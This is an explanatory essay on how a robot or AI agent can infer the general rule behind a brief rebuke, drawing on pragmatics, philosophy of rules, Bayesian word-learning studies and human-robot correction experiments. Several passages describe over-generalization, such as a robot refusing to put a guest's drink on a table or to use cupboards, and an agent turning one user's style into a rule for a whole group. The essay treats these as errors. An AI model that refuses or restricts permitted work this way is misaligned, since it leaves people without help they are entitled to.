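# Inferring the general rule behind a rebuke such as "don't do that"

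## What "don't do that" leaves open

A rebuke is an objection to something an agent has done or is doing, and it may be as short as "no" or "don't do that". The words concern a single event, but the speaker usually wants something to change afterwards, so the hearer has to work out which later actions would draw the same objection and which would be fine. Children face this task with their parents, and new employees with their managers. Robots that work around people now face it too, which has forced engineers to spell out steps that human hearers take without noticing. Part of the theory comes from pragmatics, the study of how hearers get from a speaker's words to the speaker's meaning. Psychologists have added experiments on how people learn a rule from seeing someone break it. Roboticists have built systems that respond to corrections, which include rebukes, stated alternatives ("no, gently"),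 pushes on the robot's arm and any other signal by which a person tries to change what a robot does.

*CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a robot system that learns a household's unstated requirements from objections, opens with a robot bringing a glass of water to someone working at a table. The robot sets the glass beside a laptop, near the table's edge, and the person says, "Not there." The objection could mean that drinks should stay away from laptops, or that they should stay away from table edges. If someone then moves the laptop to the middle of the table and the robot brings another glass, the first rule allows the old spot because it is now well clear of the laptop, while the second forbids it because it is still near the edge.

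Each explanation is a candidate rule, a general rule that would account for the rebuke if the person held it. The two rules refer to different features, which are measurable properties of an object, a movement or a scene. One rule refers to the glass's distance from the laptop, the other to its distance from the edge. Both distances were small on the first delivery, so the robot can't tell from that delivery alone which rule the person holds, but it still has to choose where to put the second glass.

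### The open questions

The laptop and the edge are only one of the places where "Not there" runs out. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright drew up something close to a checklist in *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of his book *Norm and Action*. A complete prescription, in his account, has six components: its character (whether the thing ought to, may or must not happen), its content, its condition of application, the authority who issues it, the subject who receives it and the occasion it is for. "Not there" makes the character plain, and the authority is presumably the person at the table. The robot has to supply nearly everything else, and for a rebuke the missing parts come to five questions:

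1. Which action did the person object to?
2. Which property of the object or the scene was at fault?
3. In which situations does the rule hold?
4. Whom does it bind?
5. Is it a norm, a standing preference or a one-off request?

Suppose the robot swings the glass over the keyboard and sets it down hard enough to spill water, all while the person is on a call. "Don't do that" could then refer to the path, the force, the timing or bringing water at all. "Not there" is more helpful because it refers to a place, but that place might be the exact spot, that side of the table or the whole table.

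If the problem was where the robot put the object, the robot still has to find out what was wrong with that spot, and considering different objects there helps distinguish the possible reasons. An empty glass can't hurt the laptop, but it can fall off the edge and break. An open steel mug of coffee would survive the fall but could ruin the keyboard. A sealed steel flask poses neither risk. If the person simply keeps that corner free for an elbow, all of these objects would be unwelcome, and so would a stapler.

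The rule may also apply only in some circumstances. Perhaps the laptop matters only while it is open, or the edge only when a small child is running round the table. Von Wright separates categorical prescriptions, which apply whenever there is an opportunity to carry them out, from hypothetical ones, which carry some further condition, such as an order to shut a window if it starts raining. He points out that nobody can work out that further condition from the content of the order, so the speaker has to mention it, which people seldom do when rebuking someone.

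Ten minutes after telling the robot "Not there," the person puts their own coffee down beside the laptop. They may have forgotten what they said, or the rule may apply only to the robot, because they distrust its grip. It is also unclear whether the rule covers a second robot in the house or a friend with a beer, since "Not there" doesn't specify who it applies to beyond whoever is holding the glass.

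The last question is what kind of demand the speaker is making. In an office that bans drinks at desks, they may be passing on a norm. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, a 2019 paper, uses a working definition in which an instruction is a norm if enough people in the community follow it and demand that others in the community follow it too. Putting milk in coffee is only a common preference, because many people do it but nobody demands it of anyone else, whereas queueing for the coffee is a norm. The speaker may instead have a standing preference, such as not having a glass at their left hand, which they want respected every time but can waive. Or they may be making a one-off request because they are about to unfold a map where the glass is, in which case the request lapses once the map is put away.

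The nineteenth-century legal theorist John Austin, whom von Wright quotes, drew a similar line between a command and a rule. A master who orders a servant to rise at a certain hour on a certain morning gives a particular command, but if he orders the servant to rise at that hour always, he lays down a rule, even though it binds one person. The same distinction arises for software agents. *TellOnce* (2026), on coding assistants that learn from their users' corrections, treats "for this refactor only, add no dependencies" as a temporary constraint that should leave no lasting preference behind. That user made the limit explicit by saying "only", which the person at the table did not do.

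Answering one question does little to settle the others, so the possibilities multiply. Three plausible answers to each of the five questions would give 243 candidate rules. Zhang and colleagues wrote down far more for their simulated robot, roughly 1,800 per site, even though their rules cover only things like colours, kinds of object and positions, and not whom a rule binds or how long it lasts.

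### Why one example cannot settle them

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrates the same problem in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, the seventh chapter of *The Concept of Law*, with two fathers taking their sons to church. One father tells his son that every man and boy must take off his hat on entering a church. The other takes off his own hat at the door and says, "Look: this is the right way to behave on such occasions." The second boy has to infer the rule from what his father did. He may wonder whether he must use the same hand, take the hat off as slowly, put it under the seat, or keep it off until they leave. Hart observes that the example leaves such doubts even on matters the father clearly had in mind, because it does not show which of its many aspects are part of the rule.

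The boy is better off than the robot because he can copy everything, including the use of the left hand, and be confident of behaving correctly, if a little stiffly. The robot can't do the same with a rebuke, which is an example of what to avoid. If it avoids only that exact event, it can still do almost everything the person might have disliked about it. If it avoids anything that resembles the event in any respect, it can't deliver water at all. The person has also given no verdict, meaning a yes or no on an action, on the other places where the robot might have put the glass.

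Stating the rule outright would help a lot in ordinary cases. Hart's first boy, who is told the rule, has only to recognize instances of clear words. But Hart argues that general words also leave some cases unsettled, though fewer. A rule against vehicles in the park plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or an electric toy car. "No drinks near the laptop" is similarly unclear about soup and tablets. Hart gives two reasons why no drafting could remove this uncertainty. People cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not settled what they want in the combinations they did not foresee. Somebody who has never thought about sealed flasks has no opinion on them, and will have to decide when the robot brings one.

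Ludwig Wittgenstein makes a related point in *Philosophical Investigations*, in a passage at the foot of section 70. Someone says, "Shew the children a game." The narrator teaches them gaming with dice, and the first speaker replies that he did not mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have thought of excluding dice when he gave the order. It seems clear that he need not have, and that his complaint is still fair, because what he meant by "a game" excluded dice anyway.

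In the glass example, the person may have had no rule in mind and felt only that the glass looked wrong there. The robot should therefore try to predict how the person would react to the next placement. That question usually has an answer, except in cases like Hart's toy car, where the person would need to make up their mind. The scope of a rebuke is the set of later cases to which it applies, whether or not the speaker pictured any of them. Zhang and colleagues call this the correction's "reach".

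### What makes interpretation possible all the same

People still understand each other most of the time, and Wittgenstein did not deny this. He remarks that a sign-post sometimes leaves room for doubt and sometimes does not. Telling someone "Stand roughly there" in a city square, with a wave of the hand and no boundary in mind, can be enough. How people understand such instructions still needs explaining.

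The usual starting point is Grice's account in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). In his view, conversation is more or less cooperative, and each party assumes that the other is contributing what its purpose requires. His maxims tell speakers to be as informative as the exchange needs and no more so (Quantity), say only what they believe and have evidence for (Quality), be relevant (Relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (Manner). Grice noted that he had framed this list too narrowly, around exchanging information, and that it needed widening to cover directing other people's actions. His own analogies already involve practical action. For example, if he is mending a car and needs four screws, he expects his helper to hand him four, not two or six.

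A hearer who assumes the speaker is cooperative can infer a lot from two words. The person at the table said only "Not there", so they presumably thought that was enough for this hearer in this scene. The reason is therefore probably one the hearer can see unaided, such as water next to a computer. If the trouble were that the cat always jumps up at that corner, a cooperative speaker would have mentioned the cat. The wording also suggests that drinks are allowed elsewhere, because a person who wanted no drinks anywhere in the room could have said so almost as quickly. This last inference is weaker than it looks, because people often rebuke in a hurry and say the first words that come to mind.

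A hearer interprets a rebuke largely by drawing on what both parties know. Grice lists the hearer's materials: the conventional meaning of the words and what they refer to, the maxims, the context, background knowledge, and the fact that both parties have all of this and know that they do. Linguists call the last item common ground, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines as the sum of people's mutual knowledge, beliefs, assumptions and perceptions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* points out, "She did it" makes little sense until something settles who "she" is and what "it" is. The same is true of the "that" in "don't do that". If the robot helped this person mop a keyboard yesterday, "Not there" is hardly ambiguous between them, but it would be ambiguous coming from a visitor who knew nothing of the accident. The developmental psychologists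 Liebal, Behne and colleagues (2009) claim more generally that the guessing at other minds that communication requires normally succeeds only within some pool of shared experience.

One limit on what a robot can infer this way comes from Grice's own theory. Grice accepted that several explanations may each make sense of a remark, and that the speaker has then conveyed only that at least one of them is true. If the laptop and the edge are equally obvious hazards, the robot can conclude only that the rebuke was about "the laptop or the edge". To narrow it further, the robot has to weigh how likely each was, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence.

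The argument from brevity also works only if the speaker has a fair idea of what the hearer can work out, and people often lack this with robots. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (Richter, Wersing and Vollmer, 2025), 150 people taught a virtual robot to solve a puzzle game. They did significantly better when they received feedback on how their intentions fitted the way the robot learns than when they received feedback only on its performance or none at all. Evidently they had started with a wrong idea of how it learns. *Tell Me What You Want (What You Really, Really Want)*, a 2024 paper on giving goals to autonomous systems, traces part of the difficulty to expectations that people hold but never express. So a robot that reasons "they would have told me if I needed to know" is relying on a judgement that the person may never have made.

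### What the mistakes cost

The robot over-generalizes if it applies a rebuke to cases the speaker would have allowed, and under-generalizes if it fails to apply it to cases the speaker would also have objected to. One wrong guess can produce both errors at once. Suppose the household doesn't want glasses near laptops, but the robot infers that it doesn't want them near table edges. If the laptop is now in the middle of the table, the robot will refuse to put a glass in the old spot, which is now harmless, and may well put it in the centre, next to the laptop.

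Under-generalization is the easier failure to notice, because the person has to repeat themselves and, at home, may lose a computer. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026), on correcting a robot's movements in words without retraining it, describes an extreme version. After the experimenters shifted the workspace, the robot missed both of its grasps, and one sentence from a person corrected the error. The system then replays that correction exactly, and each new shift or task needs a new sentence. The paper leaves open whether a robot could retain what the correction expressed and extend it to other situations.

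In a workplace, misreading a rebuke can also make people less willing to use the machine. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) tracked trust through scripted successes and failures in construction-style tasks. Trust scores rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a successful delivery and dropped to 57.0 after a failure. Willingness to try again with the robot was 90% after one failure and 63% after two. Those failures were not ignored rebukes, so this evidence is indirect, but it would be surprising if people forgave a second mistake more readily after complaining about the first.

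Over-generalizing causes inconvenience, sometimes for other people. The robot leaves the water in the kitchen, or asks permission every time it uses a coaster. A coding assistant that took "add no dependencies" as permanent would keep writing code by hand when a library would do the job better. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that keep notes about their users, includes a case in which the agent turned one user's personal style into a recommendation for a whole group. Similarly, a household robot might refuse to put a guest's drink on the table because its owner once objected to a glass.

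Over-generalizing is also harder to notice. A robot that under-generalizes will probably hear "Not there" again. But in the set-up that Zhang and colleagues use, as in most homes, the robot gets a verdict only on what it does, so it gets no feedback on spots it has stopped using. It could avoid the edges of every table in the house for months, unless it asks or someone wonders why it keeps putting the water elsewhere.

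## How to weigh a narrow rule against a wide one

A household robot is tidying a kitchen that holds 50 pieces of crockery, including 20 mugs, five of them red. The robot picks up a red mug to put it in the cupboard and someone says, "Don't do that." Suppose the robot has already worked out that the person minds it moving the mug, and only has to decide how far the objection goes. The person may want it to leave alone the red mugs, all the mugs, or all the crockery.

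These rules nest, since every red mug is a mug and every mug is crockery. A rebuke over a red mug fits all of them, as will any further rebukes over red mugs, so the robot can't choose a rule by elimination. It has to compare how plausible each rule was to begin with and how well each one predicts what happened.

Bayes' rule combines the two. Each candidate rule has a prior, which is how probable it was before the rebuke, and a likelihood, which is how probable this rebuke would be if the person held that rule. The robot multiplies prior by likelihood for every rule, then divides each product by the total so that the results add up to 1:

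posterior of a rule = (its prior × its likelihood) ÷ (the sum of prior × likelihood over all candidate rules)

The posterior is the rule's probability after the rebuke. The same calculation works for any number of candidate rules. The likelihood is harder to work out because it depends on how the rebuke came about, particularly on who chose the red mug.

### If a teacher picks the examples

Psychologists worked out one answer while studying how children learn words. A child who hears "dog" while a Dalmatian runs past could take the word to mean Dalmatians, dogs or animals, which nest just as the mugs do. In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) assume that the speaker draws examples at random from the things the word applies to. If it applies to K things, each has a 1/K chance of being drawn, so a particular series of n examples has probability (1/K)ⁿ. A meaning that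 leaves out any of the examples gets a likelihood of zero. Among the meanings that fit, smaller ones have an advantage that grows exponentially with the number of examples, which Xu and Tenenbaum call the size principle.

*Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) applies the idea to rules. The examples are violations, and a rule's size is the number of possible violations. In the kitchen, a teacher who wants the red mugs left alone has five possible examples to choose from, so the likelihood of any one is 1/5, or 0.20. The likelihood is 1/20, or 0.05, if the rule covers all mugs, and 1/50, or 0.02, if it covers all crockery. If the robot starts with equal priors, it can find each rule's posterior probability by dividing that rule's likelihood by the total, 0.27.

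| What to leave alone | Things covered | Before any rebuke | After one red mug | After three red mugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red mugs | 5 | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| All mugs | 20 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.015 |
| All crockery | 50 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.001 |

The robot can act without settling on one rule. Xu and Tenenbaum's learner judges a new object by adding the posteriors of all the hypotheses that include it. After one rebuke, the chance that a blue mug is off limits is 0.19 + 0.07, or about 0.26. After three rebukes it is under 0.02, so the robot would put the blue mugs away without hesitating.

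May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, gives a version with dice. A friend on the phone picks one die at random from a set with between 6 and 10 sides, rolls it 12 times, and gets a number below 6 every time. Any of the dice could produce that run, but the six-sided die is about 460 times more probable than the ten-sided one, which would be unlikely to roll below 6 so consistently.

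Repeating one example is weaker evidence than giving several different ones. Xu and Tenenbaum showed four-year-olds either three similar objects, each labelled once with a new word, or one object labelled three times. The children narrowed the word's meaning only when they saw three separate objects. Three objections to moving the same red mug are likewise closer to one example than to three, and the reason may be only that the mug is somebody's favourite.

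Priors matter most when there is little evidence. Xu and Tenenbaum found that people who see one Dalmatian with a new label tend to extend the label to dogs in general, but that seeing three Dalmatians leads them to restrict it to Dalmatians. They explain the broad first guess by a prior that favours familiar, mid-level categories. The kitchen robot behaves the same way if "all mugs" has a prior of 0.8 and the other two rules have 0.1 each. After one red mug, it gives "all mugs" a probability of 0.65 and "red mugs" 0.32. After three, it gives "red mugs" 0.89 and "all mugs" 0.11.

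A robot needs a prior that favours some rules over others. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that a learner who gave equal weight to every possible set of objects would always favour the set containing exactly the examples seen so far, and so would not generalize. For a rebuke to teach the robot anything about an object it hasn't touched, most logically possible rules, such as "leave alone this mug, the gravy boat and the fourth plate", must have a prior probability at or near zero.

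### Causing an outcome and allowing it

Nichols and colleagues were mainly interested in another kind of nesting. Suppose the robot sets a wet mug on the piano and hears "don't do that". The household's rule may forbid only putting wet mugs there, or it may also forbid leaving one that a guest has put there. Anything that breaks the first rule also breaks the second, so the first is narrower. Researchers call a rule act-based if it forbids only bringing an outcome about, and outcome-based (or consequence-based) if it also forbids letting the outcome happen.

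In the experiments, people saw sample violations of an unfamiliar rule and then judged whether new cases broke it. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), a post on the blog Judgment Misguided, people who had learned from cases where someone caused an outcome by acting extended the rule to other acts with other outcomes, but not to cases where someone failed to prevent the outcome. They counted omissions as violations only when the samples included omissions. According to Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, one sample violation was enough for people to read the rule as covering only acts, provided the person in the example caused the outcome intentionally.

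The size principle alone does not easily explain why one violation was enough. If there are ten ways of putting a wet mug on the piano and ten of leaving one there, the act-based rule has size 10 and the outcome-based rule size 20, so a single violation favours the act-based rule by only 2 to 1. The ratio would be much higher if learners counted every occasion on which anybody fails to move a mug, but it's hard to know what they count. The more natural reading is that people already expect rules to be act-based, and the size principle strengthens that expectation.

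Where would that expectation come from? One explanation is an innate bias. Ayars and Nichols propose instead that people learn it, because most of the rules they meet are act-based. They borrow the philosopher Nelson Goodman's term "overhypothesis" for a belief of this sort, a belief about what rules are generally like. They tested the idea in three studies:

- People learned either three outcome-based rules or three act-based rules, and then met a new one. Those who had learned outcome-based rules were more likely to think that the new rule forbade allowing the outcome.
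- Other participants learned either one outcome-based rule or three. Three made them more likely to expect the next rule to be outcome-based too.
- In the last study people saw examples of laws, either act-based ones or ones that punish accidents as well as deliberate acts. Those who saw the accident laws were more likely to think a new rule covered accidents.

Such an expectation could build up from a few examples. If a learner starts by treating every possible share of outcome-based rules in a household as equally likely, Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability that the next rule is outcome-based at 1/2 before any examples, 2/3 after one outcome-based rule and 4/5 after three. A learner who knows three such rules and then sees a single act-based violation, which favours the narrow reading 2 to 1, should still give the new rule a 0.67 probability of being outcome-based.

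The three studies are good evidence that people revise the expectation quickly, but weaker evidence about where it comes from. People could be born with a bias towards act-based rules and still revise it after a few contrary examples. Ayars and Nichols claim only that people might have acquired it by learning. May adds that the usual explanation of why act-based rules are so common, that they are easy to follow and enforce, fits both views, since it could have guided evolution as well as teaching. The origin hardly matters for a robot, but the studies suggest that a household's earlier corrections should set the robot's expectations for the next one. In a home where people have complained about an open fridge, a running tap and an unlocked door, "don't do that" said about a wet mug is more likely to cover mugs that the robot finds on the piano but did not put there.

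*Rational rules*, the book by Nichols that May reviews, bases a general account of how people acquire rules on this kind of statistical learning. May's main worry about scope is that many everyday rules are wide. People wrong each other by failing to pay debts, answer emails, wash dishes or remember birthdays. Nichols's account can accommodate wide rules, since one rebuke for an omission gives a purely act-based rule a likelihood of zero, but a learner that strongly favors narrow rules will be slow to guess wide ones. A domestic robot will presumably meet many such rules, because its job is largely to notice what needs doing.

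The Judgment Misguided post accepts that narrow learning makes sense for arbitrary rules and even for legal ones, but argues that with moral rules people should ask what the rule is for and extend it wherever it serves that purpose. Likewise, if the worry about the piano is its varnish, the rule should apply to everyone, because water damages varnish whoever put the mug there. A Bayesian can account for this by giving higher priors to rules that serve a recognizable purpose, and a robot that knows what water does to varnish might then favour the wide rule from the start. But the conclusion then depends mostly on the prior, and the size principle no longer explains much.

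### If the robot picks them

The size factor applies only when somebody who knows the rule picks an example from all its possible violations to show the learner. In the kitchen, the robot picked the red mug, perhaps because it was nearest, and the person reacted. If the robot had gone for a plate, the person would have reacted to that or stayed quiet. The example was red because of what the robot chose, so the robot can't infer the rule's size from the color.

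Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether people generalize a word differently depending on who chose the examples. They showed children and adults unfamiliar objects that fell into broad classes and narrower subclasses. In one condition the experimenter pointed to three objects of the same subclass and called each one a "fep". In the other she labelled only the first and asked the learner to point to two more, with a sticker for getting both right. Learners wanted the sticker, so they picked objects just like the first, and both groups ended up with nearly the same three examples. But those who had watched the experimenter choose applied the word only to the subclass, while those who had chosen for themselves extended it to the whole class.

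This is what the theory predicts. When the learner chooses the examples without knowing the word's meaning, every meaning that fits them has the same likelihood, whatever its size, and the rest have a likelihood of 0. Under the same assumption in the kitchen, the figures in the table above no longer hold. The three rules stay at one third each however many times the robot is rebuked over a red mug, so the chance that a blue mug is off limits stays at two thirds. A robot that wrongly applied the size principle would put that chance at 0.26 after one rebuke and below 0.02 after three, and would keep moving blue mugs with unwarranted confidence.

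How strongly people respond to the source of examples is less certain. The original adult experiment had 14 participants and the children's had 24. Lewis and Frank (2016), in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, repeated the experiment four times online and once in person, with between 41 and 500 recruits each time. All five results were in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant, including the largest, for which they had fixed the sample size in advance. When they pooled the new results with the original ones, the estimated difference between learners who watched a teacher choose the examples and learners who chose for themselves was 0.53 standard deviations, compared with 1.49 in the original adult experiment. So people probably take account of who picked the examples, but much less than the first experiment suggested.

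Researchers also dispute whether the narrowing comes from statistical reasoning at all. Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) favour an explanation based on memory and attention. Lewis and Frank report that Spencer's team found the effect disappeared when learners saw the examples one after another instead of side by side. Rebukes arrive one at a time, often days apart. A robot that logs them can compare them as easily as if they had come together, but it shouldn't assume that the person who gave them has kept track of them in the same way.

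The size principle can still be useful to a robot. If its owner points at three red mugs and says "don't touch this, or this, or this", then a knowledgeable person has picked the examples and the first table applies. Other cases fall in between. Say the robot clears a red mug, a blue mug and a plate, and the person, who has time for one remark, objects to the red mug. Under the red-mug rule, that was the only violation. If all mugs were off limits, there were two violations, and if all crockery was, there were three. Assuming the person would pick among them at random, the likelihoods are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, and the posteriors are about 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. This again favours narrow rules, but the relevant size is the number of violations the person could have mentioned on that occasion, not the number possible in the whole kitchen.

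The same doubt applies to children. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023), which is about rules that bind only some people, cites an analysis of family conversations in which parents rarely taught moral rules explicitly, and mostly did so by saying "no!" or "don't!". Much of that must be a response to something the child has just chosen to do. If so, rebukes alone can't give a child the narrow reading, even if adults infer it from violations that an experimenter has selected. A child might get it from occasions when nobody objected, for instance after the child watched a sibling draw on the wall and did nothing about it.

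### What silence is worth

Suppose the robot now moves a blue mug in front of the same person, who says nothing. For simplicity, consider only two candidate rules, "leave the red mugs" and "leave all the mugs", each with probability 0.5. If only red mugs are off limits, the probability of silence is 1. If all mugs are off limits, the person had a reason to object but didn't.

The probability of silence under the all-mugs rule depends on how often this person rebukes violations. If they rebuke 80% of them, silence has a probability of 0.2, and the probability of "red mugs" rises to 1 ÷ 1.2, or 0.83. If they rebuke only 30%, silence has a probability of 0.7, and "red mugs" rises only to 1 ÷ 1.7, or 0.59. A robot that treated the two people alike would either ignore good evidence from the first or mistake the second person's lack of interest for permission.

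Silence can also make up for the loss of the size principle. If all three rules start again at one third each and the person objects to 80% of violations, one rebuke over a red mug leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the robot then moves a blue mug and the person doesn't object, the probability of the red-mug rule rises to 0.71. That is close to the 0.74 that the size principle gave after a single rebuke, but here the robot has seen how the person responds when it moves something outside the narrow rule.

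With the person who objects 30% of the time, it takes five unchallenged blue mugs to push the probability of "red mugs" past 0.83 in the two-rule case. That assumes each silence is independent evidence, and often it won't be. Someone who is on the phone misses all five mugs. Someone who has decided that the robot never listens won't object to anything, so a long run of silence from them is about as much evidence as a single silence.

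A robot therefore needs some idea of how often people correct what they see. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. In their study, 60 people each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into holes of the same colour. For half the participants the robot was competent and would have succeeded in 75% of trials without correction. For the other half it would have succeeded in only 25%. The arm moved in one of three ways. Predictable motion was short and efficient, legible motion exaggerated the path so that an onlooker could tell early where the arm was going, and illegible motion began by heading for the wrong holes. Participants could grab the arm and redirect it at any time. They believed that it was learning from them and that their pay depended on its successes, but it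 followed a script and everyone received the full amount.

People corrected the competent robot more readily than the incompetent one, although the researchers had expected them to trust it and let its mistakes through. People failed to correct 2.8% of the competent robot's impending failures, against 11.3% of the incompetent robot's. They also interrupted 9.8% of the competent robot's good placements, against 2.0% of the incompetent robot's. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a capable robot to a higher standard and give a clumsy one the benefit of the doubt.

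Legibility affected how early people stepped in, but only in combination with the robot's competence. With legible motion, people stopped the competent robot with an average of about 16% of its path left, and the incompetent one with about 4% left. With predictable motion, the averages were 14% and 5%. Wang and colleagues found no significant effect of legibility on how accurately people judged which placements needed correcting.

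With these rates, an unchallenged blue mug and even starting odds, the two-rule example gives "red mugs" a probability of 0.97 if the robot is competent and 0.90 if it isn't. A rebuke, however, is weaker evidence when the robot is competent. A correction was then only about 10 times as likely on a bad placement as on a good one, compared with about 44 times when the robot was incompetent. A skilled robot should therefore allow a little more for the possibility that a rebuke was premature and its intended action would have been fine.

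Wang and colleagues advise trusting silence less when the robot is highly competent. They rely on the share of uncorrected trials that would have failed, which they put at 7.1% for the competent robot and 4.1% for the incompetent one. Those shares are hard to reconcile with their other results. The incompetent robot was heading for failure in 48 of its 64 trials, so a miss rate of 11.3% means that a typical participant left about five failures uncorrected, along with roughly 16 good placements. About a quarter of the uncorrected trials were therefore failures. The same calculation gives about 1% for the competent robot. Unless the paper leaves out an explanation, the miss rates look like the safer guide, and they suggest trusting silence more when the robot is competent.

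All these rates are probably close to a best case. The participants had nothing to do but watch, they could tell from the colours what counted as a mistake, and they thought money was at stake. They still missed more in the first half of the session than in the second. The groups were small, with ten people for each combination of competence and motion, and the corrections were pushes, which take more effort than a word. Somebody cooking dinner while a robot tidies behind them hasn't been told the rules, and their rate may well be nearer to 0.3 than to 0.8.

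### Acts that nobody has mentioned

The person could have objected to the blue mug on the spot but didn't. Silence can also be read a second way, by treating whatever a speaker leaves out as allowed. In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) told adults about a farm whose mice have a book of exactly two rules. For 40 of the adults, the rules barred mice from the red barn and the yellow barn. They rated a visit to the green barn 5.74 out of 6 for permissibility. Another 40 read that mice were allowed in the red barn and the yellow barn, and they rated the same visit 1.93. People infer that an unmentioned action is allowed if the rules they learn are prohibitions, but not if the rules are permissions.

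This can be a sensible inference when the speaker is a teacher who knows the rules and chooses what to mention to be as informative as possible. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) found something similar with toys. Preschoolers discovered fewer of a toy's other functions after a knowledgeable teacher demonstrated one than after the same demonstration seemed accidental. The children apparently reasoned that a teacher would have shown them more if the toy did more.

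A rebuke fits this pattern poorly. The mice had a complete rule book, whereas the person in the kitchen reacted to one mug without trying to list what else they mind. Their silence about the gravy boat is therefore very weak evidence about whether the rule covers it. A stated alternative carries the opposite risk. If the person says "you can put that one on the top shelf", a robot that reasons like the second group of adults will conclude that every other shelf is forbidden, and may start refusing to use the cupboards.

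Nichols and Gaus, in *Unspoken Rules* (2018), found that participants who had learned one prohibition and one permission still tended to assume that unmentioned acts were allowed, but less so if the act could do harm. A robot that has been told nothing about blue mugs or carving knives would likewise do well to assume it may use the mugs, but to ask before handing a knife to a child.

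## Finding the action the rebuke is about

The kitchen robot had already worked out that the person minded it moving the mug. Often that is the hard part. Suppose a robot is clearing a dinner table while a guest is still talking. It closes its gripper on the rim of the guest's half-full wine glass, lifts the glass quickly and starts to turn towards the sink. The host says, "Don't do that." The host could mean at least five things:

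- a movement, such as gripping a glass by the part people drink from
- the manner of a movement, here lifting wine fast enough to spill it
- the whole task, because the meal isn't over
- the result, which is that the guest has lost their drink
- an act that is about to happen, namely pouring the wine away

If the robot takes the rebuke to be about its grip, it will pick up the next glass by the stem and still carry it off. If it takes the rebuke to be about the whole task, it may leave the dirty plates on the table.

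### One event, several descriptions

In her book *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gives the example of a man pumping water. By moving his arm up and down, he works the pump, refills a house's water supply and, because someone has contaminated the source, poisons the people who live there. Anscombe argues that he performs one action with four descriptions, each of which depends on wider circumstances than the last.

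Someone who shouts "Stop that!" at the man could have any of these descriptions in mind. A doctor worried about his shoulder would be satisfied if he switched arms. A neighbour kept awake by the squeaking would want him to oil the handle. Someone concerned for the household would want the water to be clean, whoever did the pumping.

Rules based on different descriptions of an action can overlap without one containing the other, unlike the rules about red mugs, mugs and crockery. A rule against gripping rims also applies when the robot lays the table, and a rule against clearing too early also applies to plates. Ordinary events can therefore help show which rule the host meant. If the robot later holds clean glasses by the rim while setting them out, and the host watches and says nothing, the grip probably wasn't the problem. Some descriptions raise further questions. A rule about the result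 may also forbid letting that result happen, and if the gripper slipped, the host may be objecting to a botched movement that would have been fine if done properly.

### Sharing out a late "no"

Timing is the most obvious clue, since people mostly object to something they have just seen. But they take a moment to react, and by then a robot arm may be doing something else.

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) deals with the problem of matching feedback to actions in TAMER, a framework in which people train a software agent by pressing buttons or saying "yes" and "no". The agent learns to predict how much the trainer will approve of each action in each situation, then takes the action with the highest prediction. When its actions are several seconds apart, the agent can attribute the feedback to the latest one. When it acts several times a second, people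 can't respond to one action before the next begins.

TAMER treats the delay between an action and its feedback as uncertain. As *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, the designer chooses a probability curve for how long people take to respond, an idea inspired by experiments on how quickly people find things in a visual search. The agent uses this curve to calculate, for each recent moment, the probability that the feedback was about that moment.

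Say the host's "no" comes at 3.0 seconds, and people's delays are evenly spread between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds. The host must then be reacting to something that happened between 2.2 and 2.8 seconds. The robot's grasp gave way to the lift at 2.4 seconds, so the shares are:

blame on the grasp = (2.4 − 2.2) ÷ 0.6 = 1/3

blame on the lift = (2.8 − 2.4) ÷ 0.6 = 2/3

If the arm began turning towards the sink at 2.9 seconds, the turn gets no blame, because the host couldn't have reacted to it that quickly.

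It makes most sense to read these shares as probabilities, since the host may well have objected to only one of the two actions. Some systems divide up the penalty instead. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), a survey, describes a method that multiplies the feedback by each action's share. A "no" scored as −1 would count as −0.33 against the grasp and −0.67 against the lift, even if the host had no complaint about lifting. Over many rebukes this error should mostly correct itself, because the action that causes them will keep appearing in the window. After one rebuke, the robot would do better to stay uncertain about which action was at fault.

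The shares also leave out everything the robot knows apart from the timing, because they are only likelihoods in the Bayesian sense. If hosts are three times as likely to mind a gripper on the rim as a brisk lift, the odds of grasp to lift change from 1:2 to 3:2, and the grasp becomes the more probable target of the rebuke at 60%.

The grasp's share also depends heavily on the assumed delay. If the host might take anywhere from 0.2 to 2 seconds to react, the window runs from 1.0 to 2.8 seconds, and the grasp's share rises to 1.4 ÷ 1.8, or 78%, provided the grasp had begun by 1.0. According to the 2021 survey, researchers have hardly explored which curve is best, and often use an even spread capped at the average human reaction time. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) applies a gamma curve, a lopsided hump with a long tail, to spoken feedback. *Feedback Manipulation Regularization*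 (2026) compares windows of 300, 600 and 1,000 milliseconds on a simulated task and reports success rates of 69%, 71% and 76%. The standard deviations were above 40 percentage points, so it's hard to tell whether the wider window helped.

### When people are late on purpose

A rebuke can come later than reaction time alone would explain. A host might see the robot tilting a tray, assume it will right itself, and speak up several seconds later when the glasses begin to slide. A robot that considered only its actions from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds before the rebuke would miss the tilt and blame whatever it did as the glasses slid, perhaps turning a corner.

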